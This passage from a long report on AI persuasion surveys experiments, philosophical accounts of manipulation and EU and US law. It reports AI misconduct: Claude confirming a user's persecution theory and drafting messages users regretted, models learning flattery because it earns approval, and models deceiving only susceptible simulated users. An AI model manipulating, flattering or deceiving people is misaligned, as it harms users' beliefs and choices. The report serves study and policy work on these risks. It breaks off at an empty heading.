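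People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue had a significant association with behaviour. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the differences. The model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little.

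Counting cues is also difficult. The judging model was correct about 95% of the time on clear cases, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include borderline cases. Such errors would tend to hide real associations, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 30.3% and 8.8%. A developer who trained a model to avoid the eight cues could not assume that it had become less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to measure cues and effects separately.

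The petition result also mixes changes of opinion with readiness to act. The website showed each person a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures only on the side that the model or the cards had promoted, so the count could rise simply because more people ended up on that side. If everyone who began on the promoted side or in the middle finished on it, about 77% of the people who used the model with cues ended there, compared with 69% of those who saw the cards. Of these people, roughly 52% and 49% signed, respectively. On that assumption, more than half of the gain in signatures came from changed opinions. The British petition experiments measure readiness to act more directly, because the petition did not depend on what people had come to believe.

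### Whether the order of the tasks raised compliance

Commitment escalation was not one of the cues, but the experiment had a structure similar to it. In the policy task, people stated an opinion, heard one side and stated an opinion again. The website then asked whether they would sign a petition for that opinion, and invited those who said yes to write a few words in support. After that, everyone could donate part of their bonus to a group that campaigned for the same thing. In the finance task, people learned that their investment plan was final before they decided whether to stake real money on it.

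Akbulut and colleagues used this order to test how far people would go, and they did not examine the order's effect. A reasonable inference is that the order itself could have raised compliance. Writing in support of a cause is an active commitment, and someone who has just made it may find it awkward to keep the whole bonus.

If so, the effect would have occurred in all three groups, including the one that saw only cards. The odds ratios would not show it, because they compare groups that went through the same steps. It could still have affected the comparison indirectly, because the model persuaded more people to sign than the cards did, so more of the people who talked to it had just made a commitment when they were asked for money.

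Presenting the petition first could equally have lowered donations, because a second request made immediately after the first can backfire. In the policy task, 12% to 15% of participants donated, but no group was asked only for money, so it is unclear whether this rate is high or low. Researchers could find out by asking a random half of participants to donate before mentioning the petition.

### How often conversations put users' judgement at risk

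In all of these experiments, researchers gave the AI system an aim or a slant and then measured its effect, so the results can't show how often harmful influence occurs in ordinary use. To investigate that question, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to examine about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values, which they call disempowerment.

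About 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution. About 1 in 2,100 carried a serious risk to value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 carried a serious risk to actions. In the last group, Claude often wrote complete messages for people to send to a partner or relative. Mild cases were much more common, with each type appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The rates were highest for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and close to zero for software development.

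At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations would be severe cases of the first type. Although the share is small, that is many people for one week, and other chatbots have many more users than Claude.

These figures do not count cases of manipulation. Anthropic stresses that users were mostly not passive victims, since they asked what to do or write and usually accepted the answer with little objection. The researchers measured the potential for harm because they could rarely see what happened after a conversation. They examined conversations one at a time, so they would have missed a commitment that built up over several days. They were also not looking for cues such as the order of a list, so they might have missed a shopping assistant that quietly favoured a sponsor.

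The team also studied conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

Users gave these troubling conversations a thumbs up more often than usual, which is consistent with the praise for bad advisers in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. This is a problem for any developer who trains a model on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering reply.

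Approval was lower than usual when people showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote that they immediately regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them kept rating their conversations favourably. A developer who relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would probably miss them.

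## Where philosophers place the line between influence and manipulation, 1996 to 2026

Experiments can measure how much a hidden aim or a small commitment influences people, but not whether it wrongs them. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether it does. They agree about plain swindles but disagree about many of the milder methods that researchers have given to chatbots.

### Five test cases

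The differences are easiest to see when each test is applied to the same examples:

- An online shop flashes a brand's name too briefly for customers to notice, just before they choose a drink.
- A shopping agent offers a laptop for £400, waits for the customer to say yes, and then adds a £45 charge that the operator had planned from the start.
- A charity's chatbot announces that it will ask for a signature, then a message to a friend, then a donation, because people who start small tend to give more.
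- An assistant reminds a user, who is about to order a book from a large chain, that they once said they wanted to support local shops.
- A smoker joins a quitting programme and asks it to hold her to a pledge. When she writes that she wants a cigarette, it shows her the pledge and asks her to wait ten minutes.

For now, assume that the flashed name works.

### Leading someone into a mistake

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compared manipulation to operating three levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. People act manipulatively when they try to move someone's levers away from these settings.

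A manipulator doesn't have to say anything false. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack mentions that Jill's employer may lay people off, hoping she will become anxious and give in. The layoffs are a real possibility, but they have nothing to do with the holidays.

In Noggle's account, the settings that count are the ones the influencer thinks are ideal for the other person. He modelled this on lying. People who assert something they believe is false are lying even if it turns out to be true. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept of manipulation.

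The main advantage of Noggle's account is that it explains why the same method can be acceptable in one setting and manipulative in another. A psychologist who uses conditioning to help patients want what they already think worthwhile is giving therapy. Someone who describes a famine vividly so that a listener gives it the weight it deserves is using moral persuasion. A list of forbidden techniques could not separate therapy from brainwashing, or moral persuasion from playing on the emotions. If Noggle is right, nobody can condemn or excuse priming and commitment techniques as a class.

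The hardest case for the account is a sincere advertiser, an example Noggle credits to Gillian Brock. Suppose one advertiser honestly believes a car will make its buyer youthful, another knows it won't, and both run the same advertisement. Customers make the same mistake in both cases, but on this account only the second advertiser has acted manipulatively. Noggle accepts this, comparing the first to a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat. The sincere advertiser may still deserve criticism on other grounds, such as carelessness with the facts. The test is also difficult to apply to a company, where hundreds of people may disagree about what is good for a customer.

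Nagging is another difficulty, because a parent who gives in and buys the phone may hold no false belief and feel no inappropriate emotion. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) therefore widened the account, defining manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Pressure counts because it gets people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Shlomo Cohen has questioned this step. The parent might correctly judge that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, in which case buying it would not go against their better judgement.

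### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. Persuasion appeals openly to that power, and coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. A manipulator exploits a weakness that the target doesn't notice. In a related article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that the target could not easily become aware of the influence even by trying.

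One of their examples is Uber, which showed drivers messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" when they tried to log off. Drivers could read the message but might not have realised that Uber had picked an arbitrary target because people dislike stopping just short of a goal.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects this account but sets out the best argument for it. It is hard to explain what is wrong with manipulation if its victims act willingly, or how it differs from coercion if they act unwillingly. The account solves this problem because victims can choose willingly without knowing about the influence on their choice.

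But people often manipulate each other openly. Someone being guilt-tripped usually knows what is happening, and so does a teenager whose friends are pressing them to smoke. Concealment isn't sufficient for manipulation either, since a patient may be unaware of a nurse assisting in their operation. Klenk also points out that, on this view, the concealment has to succeed. If a customer sees through a sales trick and buys anyway out of embarrassment, the seller has only attempted manipulation.

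Other philosophers require only that the influencer's intentions be hidden. This fits the laptop case better, because the customer sees the extra charge but not the plan behind it. It still leaves out the teenager's friends, who are open about what they want.

### Reflection, self-interest and carelessness

In essays from 2015 and 2016, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. In *Manipulation*, he begins a chapter on definitions with an experiment that Facebook ran in 2012. For a week, the company showed some of 689,003 users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to find out whether their moods would change. The experiment seems troubling because Facebook tried to change people's feelings without giving them anything to consider, even though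 the posts were genuine and sadness may be a reasonable response to sad news.

Under this test, some influences that seem harmless also count as manipulation. A person who shouts "Duck!" leaves no time for reflection, and graphic pictures of diseased lungs may discourage smokers without telling them anything new. Sunstein can reply that these influences are justified, or that they engage reflection enough for the circumstances, but the second reply depends on how much reflection counts as enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein now doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, and thinks an approximate definition will do for a legal right against it.

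In a 2014 article, Anne Barnhill kept Noggle's idea of falling short of an ideal and added a condition about self-interest. The shortfall must be of a kind that is usually bad for the person, or likely to be bad for them in the circumstances. This condition explains why people rarely complain about a friend who cheers them up by making the future look slightly brighter than it is. The influence must also act directly on someone's attitudes, so a shop doesn't manipulate anyone by lowering its prices.

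A well-meant deception is the strongest counterexample. Suppose a coach falsely tells a swimmer that she has just beaten her best time, so that she will race with confidence. The belief will probably help her, since confidence usually helps swimmers, but many people would still say the coach manipulated her.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Manipulators choose a method because it works and disregard whether it shows the other person any reason to do what they want. This covers both open manipulation, such as the guilt trip, and hidden manipulation, such as the flashed brand name. It also applies to software that keeps whichever message gets the most clicks. The account's weakness is that people often choose harmless methods purely because they work. A father sings a lullaby to get his baby to sleep without trying to show the baby reasons for sleeping, and an applicant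 wears a smart jacket to an interview without asking whether it is evidence of ability.

### Applying the accounts to the cases

| Case | Mistake (Noggle) | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Against self-interest (Barnhill) | Carelessness (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashed brand name | Usually | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Charge added after a yes | Yes | Yes, if the customer misses the plan | Partly | Yes | Yes |
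| Charity bot that explains its steps | Only if it creates a false sense of duty | No | Mostly no | Only if it creates a false sense of duty | Yes, if the steps are there only because they work |
| Reminder of a stated value | No, if the value is relevant | No, if its purpose is open | No | No | No, if the designers cared whether it was relevant |
| Smoking pledge | No | No | No | No | No, if it shows her reasons to wait |

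The flashed name is the clearest case of manipulation, although on Noggle's 1996 account a shopkeeper who sincerely believes that the drink is the best choice for each customer is not manipulating them. The added charge is nearly as clear a case, because leaving out a cost that matters resembles another of Noggle's examples, a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation pays for salaries. The case for calling it manipulation is weaker under Sunstein's test, because the customer eventually sees the full price and can reconsider.

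The accounts differ most about the charity bot. It hides nothing, so Susser and colleagues would have to say that it does not manipulate donors. Klenk's verdict would depend on why the charity chose small steps. If it chose them to let donors learn about the cause before giving money, it has shown some care for donors' reasons. If it kept them only because they raised more money in a test, the influence is careless, even if the bot describes it openly. Noggle would ask whether the charity wants donors to feel bound by their signature when they are not.

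The reminder becomes more questionable if local shops secretly pay for it. The user's stated value is still just as relevant, but the user would probably want to know about the payment. If the smoking programme told the smoker that her children would be ashamed of her, it would be manipulative on Noggle's account, even if she stopped smoking, because it would be trying to make her feel shame she doesn't deserve.

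### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Many think there is a presumption against it that stronger considerations can outweigh, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Noggle holds a version of this view, in which the presumption exists because mistakes are bad.

Sarah Buss defended manipulation more broadly in 2005. She argued that a manipulator usually relies on the victim to make a choice, and so doesn't take away the victim's capacity to choose. She also denied that a rational person would want to be free of all manipulation. Courtship, for example, involves much calculated charm and concealment, and many people would be sorry to lose it.

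One reply is that autonomy includes being able to achieve one's own aims. A customer with false information about a laptop can still choose, but is less likely to get the laptop they want. The courtship example is also a weak defense of the shopping agent. Both people in a courtship know roughly what is going on and can do the same to each other, while the customer may not know that the agent is trying to influence them.

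Cohen goes further than Buss and argues that manipulation is not even typically bad. He uses the word broadly enough to include the small tricks that put nervous guests at ease. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies introduce a debate between Cohen and Noggle, who published books on the subject within months of each other. Cohen and Noggle disagree partly about how broadly to use the word, since anyone who counts every tactful evasion as manipulation will find most manipulation harmless.

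Defenders of nudges, which steer choices without forbidding any of them, also argue that influence is unavoidable. A canteen manager has to put some food at eye level, and a surgeon who reports both the survival rate and the death rate has to mention one of them first. They conclude that choosing the direction of this influence deliberately can't be manipulative.

The fact that some influence is inevitable doesn't show that a particular influence is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man on a crowded train who is bound to bump into other passengers, and who uses this as cover for pushing a rival out of the door so that the rival will be late for a job interview. He couldn't avoid bumping into people, but he could have avoided that push. Similarly, a shopping assistant has to list some product first, so having an order is innocent, but it doesn't have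 to start with the product that earns the operator the largest commission. It could sort by price, ask what the user cares about or shuffle the order.

### Whether a past commitment gives a reason to act

Commitment techniques, unlike priming, raise the question of whether an earlier yes gives someone a good reason to say yes again. If it does, reminding them of it may be ordinary persuasion. If it gives them only a feeling of obligation, the requester may be exploiting that feeling.

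A promise clearly creates a reason to act. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that the obligation arises from knowingly giving someone an assurance that they want. The neighbour who signed the playground petition gave nobody such an assurance about Saturday, so signing did not create this kind of obligation.

A private decision is a harder case. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out in the 1980s that if deciding to do something created a reason to do it, people could make a foolish act reasonable just by deciding on it. Yet someone who drops every plan at the first temptation also seems irrational. Richard Holton describes weakness of will as irrationally failing to stick to a resolution, and willpower as the effort not to reconsider one. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) accepts his description of weakness and argues that the hard part is trusting one's own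 judgement reasonably when desires are unruly and the judgement may be wrong.

This suggests that an earlier decision deserves weight when the person was better placed to judge then than now. The smoker and the laptop customer may feel the same pull towards consistency, but only the smoker has good reason to follow it, because she made her pledge calmly and is now struggling with a craving. The customer's earlier yes should count for very little, because they said it before they knew the full price and are better informed now.

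A stated value can also be evidence of what someone cares about. A user who once said, unprompted, that they wanted to support local shops may have forgotten it, and a reminder gives them something useful to consider. The evidence is weaker when a chatbot has just prompted the statement with a leading question. In the commitment escalation strategy from the petition experiments, a person might agree that farm animals deserve protection and be asked to sign two minutes later. The animals' suffering was already a reason to sign, and the person's agreement adds almost nothing to it.

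The last step of that strategy, an explicit promise to sign today, looks more binding. But a chatbot has no plans that a broken promise would upset, though the campaign behind it might have some. Many ethicists also think manipulation can invalidate consent, and by the same reasoning, a promise would be less binding if the person who obtained it concealed their aim.

Commitment techniques therefore fit poorly with the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) similarly argues that people who are nudged can reason well and still guide themselves towards the designer's goal. On this view, the people most vulnerable to a low-ball offer are those who take keeping their word seriously,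 which is normally a virtue.

### Priming that does not work

The verdict on the flashed brand name assumed that the name influenced customers. The evidence for such effects is weak, so many attempts at priming probably change nothing. Whether they are still wrong depends on where the harm lies. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, distinguish outcome harm, such as losing money, from process harm, which comes from the technique itself. Someone who hands over £50 because of threats loses the same sum as someone who does so after a friendly reminder of a promise, but has also been frightened.

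If the flash does nothing, it causes no outcome harm. On Noggle's 1996 account, the shop still does wrong by trying, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. On the hidden-influence account, the shop has only attempted to manipulate. Thomas Douglas defends a right against actions that significantly alter a person's mental states by processes insensitive to reasons, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), and a cue that alters nothing would not violate that right.

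The attempt may still be wrong because of the risk it creates for others. A company rarely knows beforehand that a cue is useless, and an average effect near zero doesn't prove that nobody responds. If the flash changed one decision in 10,000, it would change 1,000 purchases in a shop where 10 million customers each made one decision. Sticking pins in a doll may show malice, but it exposes nobody to a comparable risk.

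The Facebook experiment shows that one of the two kinds of harm can occur with very little of the other. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words. Many people were angry when the results appeared in 2014, and much of the criticism was that Facebook had not asked users for specific consent. Since the measured effect on any one person was tiny, they were objecting mainly to the process.

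An ineffective prime is therefore at most a minor wrong, less serious than an effective sales trick. If the company knows its hidden messages don't work and sells them to advertisers anyway, the advertisers are the main victims.

### Manipulation without intentions

Noggle's 1996 definition requires an intention to lead someone astray. A language model may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, but if an operator writes a prompt telling it to promote a bad product, the operator's intention is enough to meet the definition. The definition is harder to apply to a model that learns to flatter people because flattery earned high ratings during training. Its developers may never have wanted it to mislead anyone.

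Manipulation may not need a conscious plan, even among people. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which seems to be the purpose, although she doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for the manipulator to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how to get them to do it.

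Philosophers extend these ideas to software in several ways. Some drop the requirement of intention. Others keep it and say that software can manipulate only in a looser sense, or that its influence merely resembles manipulation. Another option, close to Klenk's account, is to blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. Klenk adds that whether a firm is using a technology as a tool to manipulate people is a separate question from whether that same technology is itself an agent of manipulation.

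In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that an AI system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. A system has such an incentive when changing the person would help it score well on what its training rewards. Because the definition says "as though", researchers can look for manipulation in the system's behavior without making any claim about its inner life.

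Suppose that a model tells lonely users they are right about everything. To test whether it does this because flattery wins approval, researchers could retrain it with a reward that no longer depends on users' approval. If the flattery disappears, it was probably there because of its effect on approval. If it remains, the model may only be copying a style common in its training text. In an experiment with simulated users that Carroll and others published in 2025, the models deceived the few users who were susceptible and treated the rest properly. This is even stronger evidence that the behaviour depends on its effect, because a fixed habit of speech would not vary with users' susceptibility.

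This approach requires manipulation to be covert, which brings back the problem of the open guilt trip. A companion app that pleads with users to stay might not count as manipulation. A behavioural test also can't determine who is to blame. Software can't feel remorse or pay compensation, so responsibility has to fall on the people who trained it, deployed it or ignored signs of trouble.

### Whether disclosure or consent is a cure

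On the hidden-influence account, fully disclosed influence is not manipulation. Noggle rejected that idea in 1996, observing that people can know they are being tempted and still give in. Experiments support his objection. As described earlier, warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care and told them that one option had been preselected. That option still influenced their choices.

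Disclosure can even become a tactic. In 2013, Christopher Carpenter pooled 42 studies of a technique in which the requester tells the other person they are free to refuse, and found that it made people more likely to agree. The reminder is true and respectful, and a charity bot would do well to include it, but an operator could also add it just because it raises donations.

Telling people the relevant fact in time is a better remedy than describing the method in general terms. The laptop customer learns very little from "This assistant uses persuasive techniques", but "The final price is £445" removes the trick entirely if the customer sees it before agreeing.

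Consent goes further, because the person chooses the influence, as with a commitment device. In a trial published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account in which they deposited their own money for six months. They got the money back if a urine test then found no nicotine, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. On average, everyone offered the account, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. If the offer helped only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 ÷ 0.11).

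An American trial by Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) found the same reluctance. Of the smokers assigned to a programme that paid them for quitting, 90% accepted, compared with 14% of those assigned to a programme that required them to risk a $150 deposit. The deposit seemed to work better for people who would have accepted either programme, but the simple reward helped more smokers quit overall because far more of them accepted it.

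Nearly every smoker in such a trial has some wish to quit, yet most declined to risk their own money on it. A company therefore can't assume that a user who has a goal wants to be pressured to reach it. An app that starts quoting old resolutions to all its users lacks the permission that the smoker in the test case gave by asking for the pledge.

People can also freely agree to a commitment device that harms them. Anett John (2020) offered people in the Philippines a savings plan with regular payments and let them choose their own penalty for missing a payment. The offer increased savings on average, but 55% of those who took the plan defaulted and paid the penalty. The evidence suggested that many had misjudged how they would behave and chosen penalties too small to keep them saving.

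The hardest case is a user who asked to be held to a pledge and now wants to be released. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation seems to support her autonomy, and most people would forgive it, but an honest way to help would have been better. The smoking programme can usually help honestly by showing the user her pledge, asking for a delay and reminding her why she wanted to quit, without inventing medical facts or making it difficult to leave the programme. Letting the user cancel the arrangement after a day's wait would respect both her earlier decision and her right to change it.

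### What lay people count as manipulation

Muir and colleagues asked 164 people in Britain to rate 40 techniques that one person might use on another in conversation. On the main scale, 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. Participants also rated how harmful each technique was, how well it would work on them, how little choice it would leave them and how well it hid the speaker's intentions.

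| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harm | Hidden intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 3.54 |
| Asking for favours | 2.55 | 2.48 | 3.62 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 |
| Reminding someone of commitments | 4.06 | 3.44 | 2.99 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 |
| Making someone feel indebted | 4.86 | 4.42 | 2.98 |
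| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 |

Participants rated reminding someone of a commitment almost exactly at the point marked "manipulation". They expected it to be one of the most effective techniques and thought it would leave them about as little choice as intimidation would. When the researchers sorted the ratings into two groups by their overall pattern, 95 of the 157 ratings of this technique fell into the manipulative or coercive group and 62 into the persuasive one.

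The results also count against the idea that people think of manipulation as hidden. Participants thought speakers' intentions were more obvious in manipulative and coercive techniques than in persuasive ones. Friendliness, humour and storytelling were among the techniques that hid intentions best. Harm was a better guide than hidden intentions to what people called manipulative, which is closer to Barnhill's account than to that of Susser and colleagues.

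However, the instructions may have produced some of this pattern. Participants had to imagine someone urging them to do something they might not want to do, such as handing over money, working for free or stealing from an employer. In that setting, a reminder of a commitment obviously serves the speaker. People might judge the same reminder very differently if it came from a programme they had joined to quit smoking. The main scale also placed manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, which is a disputed theory.

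The list didn't include priming or a planned sequence of requests, and the scenario involved two people, not a person and a chatbot. Muir and colleagues think perceptions matter particularly for language models, because users can't check a model's intentions to decide whether it is manipulating them. Researchers could learn more by describing the five test cases to people and varying who benefits, whether the user asked for the influence and whether it works.

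## Laws and company rules on manipulative AI, 2021 to 2026

The European Union has banned some manipulative AI systems. Consumer laws in Europe and the United States cover many sales tricks, whether or not they use AI. AI developers have also published their own rules.

### What the EU ban requires

The EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, has applied since 2 February 2025 to companies that sell AI systems and to those that use them. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system breaks the rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

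- It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

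The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets them in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, but the American law firm Paul, Weiss predicts in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* that courts and regulators will probably find them persuasive.

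The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include text that flashes by too quickly to notice, speech hidden under other sounds, and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. A purposefully manipulative technique aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. A chatbot that learned to manipulate people during training can break the rule even if nobody intended it to, unless the behaviour is merely incidental and the developer took suitable precautions.

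The ban can apply even when people notice the influence, if they cannot resist it. It is therefore broader than the philosophical account that says manipulation is always hidden, and in principle it could cover a guilt trip.

The Commission borrows from consumer law to judge whether a technique distorts behaviour. A regulator has to prove that the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, but not that anyone's behaviour actually changed. If a system tailors its messages to each user, the regulator can consider the effect on a particular person instead.

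The harm must be serious, and it can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. For example, the Commission says the ban does not apply to a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A subliminal message is therefore not automatically illegal under this article, although the EU separately bans such messages in broadcast advertising.

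Since 2 August 2025, regulators have been able to fine a company that violates the prohibitions up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines can be so large, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

### How the ban changed after 2021

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, was much shorter.

| Condition | 2021 draft | Final text |
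|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal only | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Distortion of behaviour | The system's purpose | The system's purpose or its effect |
| Impaired decision | No separate condition | Required |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any kind, if significant |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the longer list of techniques to amendments by the European Parliament.

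Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the draft for targeting hidden content when the danger lies in hidden intent. If a tobacco company pays influencers to include cigarettes in their posts, teenagers can see the cigarettes but may not realise that someone is trying to sell them.

Cohen also doubted that anyone could say when a message becomes subliminal. Whether a person notices a brief image depends on their age, tiredness and what else they are attending to, and software could learn to show it when a particular user is least alert. A legal standard based on the average person would give the least protection to people who are unlikely to notice such images. Violations would also be hard to prove, because companies that hide messages are unlikely to report themselves, and a message that a viewer has spotted is arguably no longer subliminal.

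In the draft, Article 5(1)(b), a companion ban on exploiting vulnerable people, covered only weaknesses due to age or disability. Cohen objected that AI systems can find and exploit a weakness in anyone. The draft also defined harm too narrowly to include damage to democracy, such as when a campaign manipulates voters without injuring any of them.

The final text addresses the objection about hidden intent fairly well, because manipulative or deceptive techniques can use content that everyone sees. It only partly addresses the objection about individual weaknesses. Article 5(1)(b) still protects listed groups, which now include people in a particular social or economic situation, but the Commission says that exploiting someone's loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

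Financial harm now counts, but the Commission treats harm to society mainly as something that can add to harm to individuals. Regulators must still connect the technique to the decision and the decision to the harm, which Cohen expected to be a major obstacle. They must also show that the new condition about impaired decisions is met.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the ban on manipulation remains in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the changes simplify the law but keep its main provisions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the member states' final approval at the end of June. The amendments also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*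 (2026).

### A hidden message and an open sequence of requests

Two earlier test cases show how the conditions apply. One is the shop that flashes a soft drink's name, and the other is the charity chatbot that explains its sequence of requests.

| Condition | Flashed brand name | Charity chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Clearly subliminal | Doubtful, because the chatbot explains its method |
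| Distortion and impaired decision | Easy to allege, but the evidence for such effects is weak | Possible, if people feel unable to refuse |
| Significant harm | No | No |

Neither breaks the rule, because the harm is too small. The rule also might not apply to the shop, since a program that shows every customer the same flash may not be an AI system.

Suppose instead that an AI system uses each technique to sell a risky investment, and that customers lose most of their savings. The hidden message meets the first condition. The Commission gives a very similar example, a chatbot that flashes brief cues to push people into harmful financial decisions. The regulator would mainly struggle to show that the flashes could have caused the purchases, because experiments have found weak effects at best.

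In the stepwise version, a chatbot might ask a customer to say they want to provide for their grandchildren, then to invest £50, then £500, and then most of their savings. The chat log would record each step, and the loss would be obvious. But the regulator would have to show that the steps were manipulation and not lawful persuasion. The Commission describes lawful persuasion as transparent, accurate and respectful of people's freedom to choose. A company whose chatbot had explained its method and the risks would have a strong defence.

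The hidden message is therefore easier to bring under the ban, although there is better evidence that commitment techniques change what people do.

The Commission's closest example to a commitment sequence is an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, for digital rewards and praise. It appears under Article 5(1)(b), which doesn't require an impaired decision. The same sequence of investments would probably be easier to prosecute if the company had aimed it at older people with failing memories.

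The harm condition leaves a gap for small individual losses. If a chatbot talks a million people into spending €5 each on something they don't want, its operator gains €5 million. The Commission says that the number of victims matters, but that the effect on individuals must always be significant.

### Subscriptions and consumer law

Consumer law has no such threshold, so it can deal with some of those small losses. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can count as misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The Digital Services Act also bans dark patterns, which are designs that lead users into choices they would not otherwise make, but only on online platforms such as marketplaces and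 social networks.

Raising the laptop's price from £400 to £445 after the customer agrees to buy it would also be a problem in Britain. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has required traders to include compulsory charges in the price they first show.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies largely on a 2010 law about online subscriptions. The law requires companies to state the important terms before they collect payment details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC sued Amazon under this law in 2023, alleging that the company had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made it difficult to cancel. Amazon staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without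 admitting wrongdoing.

The FTC also wrote a general rule requiring companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects. The FTC has since begun work on a replacement, and it can still bring cases under the 2010 law.

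Since June 2026, EU traders have had to provide an online button for withdrawing from a contract, but it only helps customers who still have a right to withdraw, which usually lasts 14 days. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, which could cover dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions, and scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text.

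These laws work best against missing information and difficult exits. They would stop a low-ball offer that conceals a charge, but not a foot-in-the-door sequence in which every request is clear and every step is easy to reverse. Customers who stay with Prime because they can't find the cancellation page aren't staying out of a wish to be consistent, so regulators can learn little from a victory over Amazon about how to handle commitment techniques.

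### What developers promise

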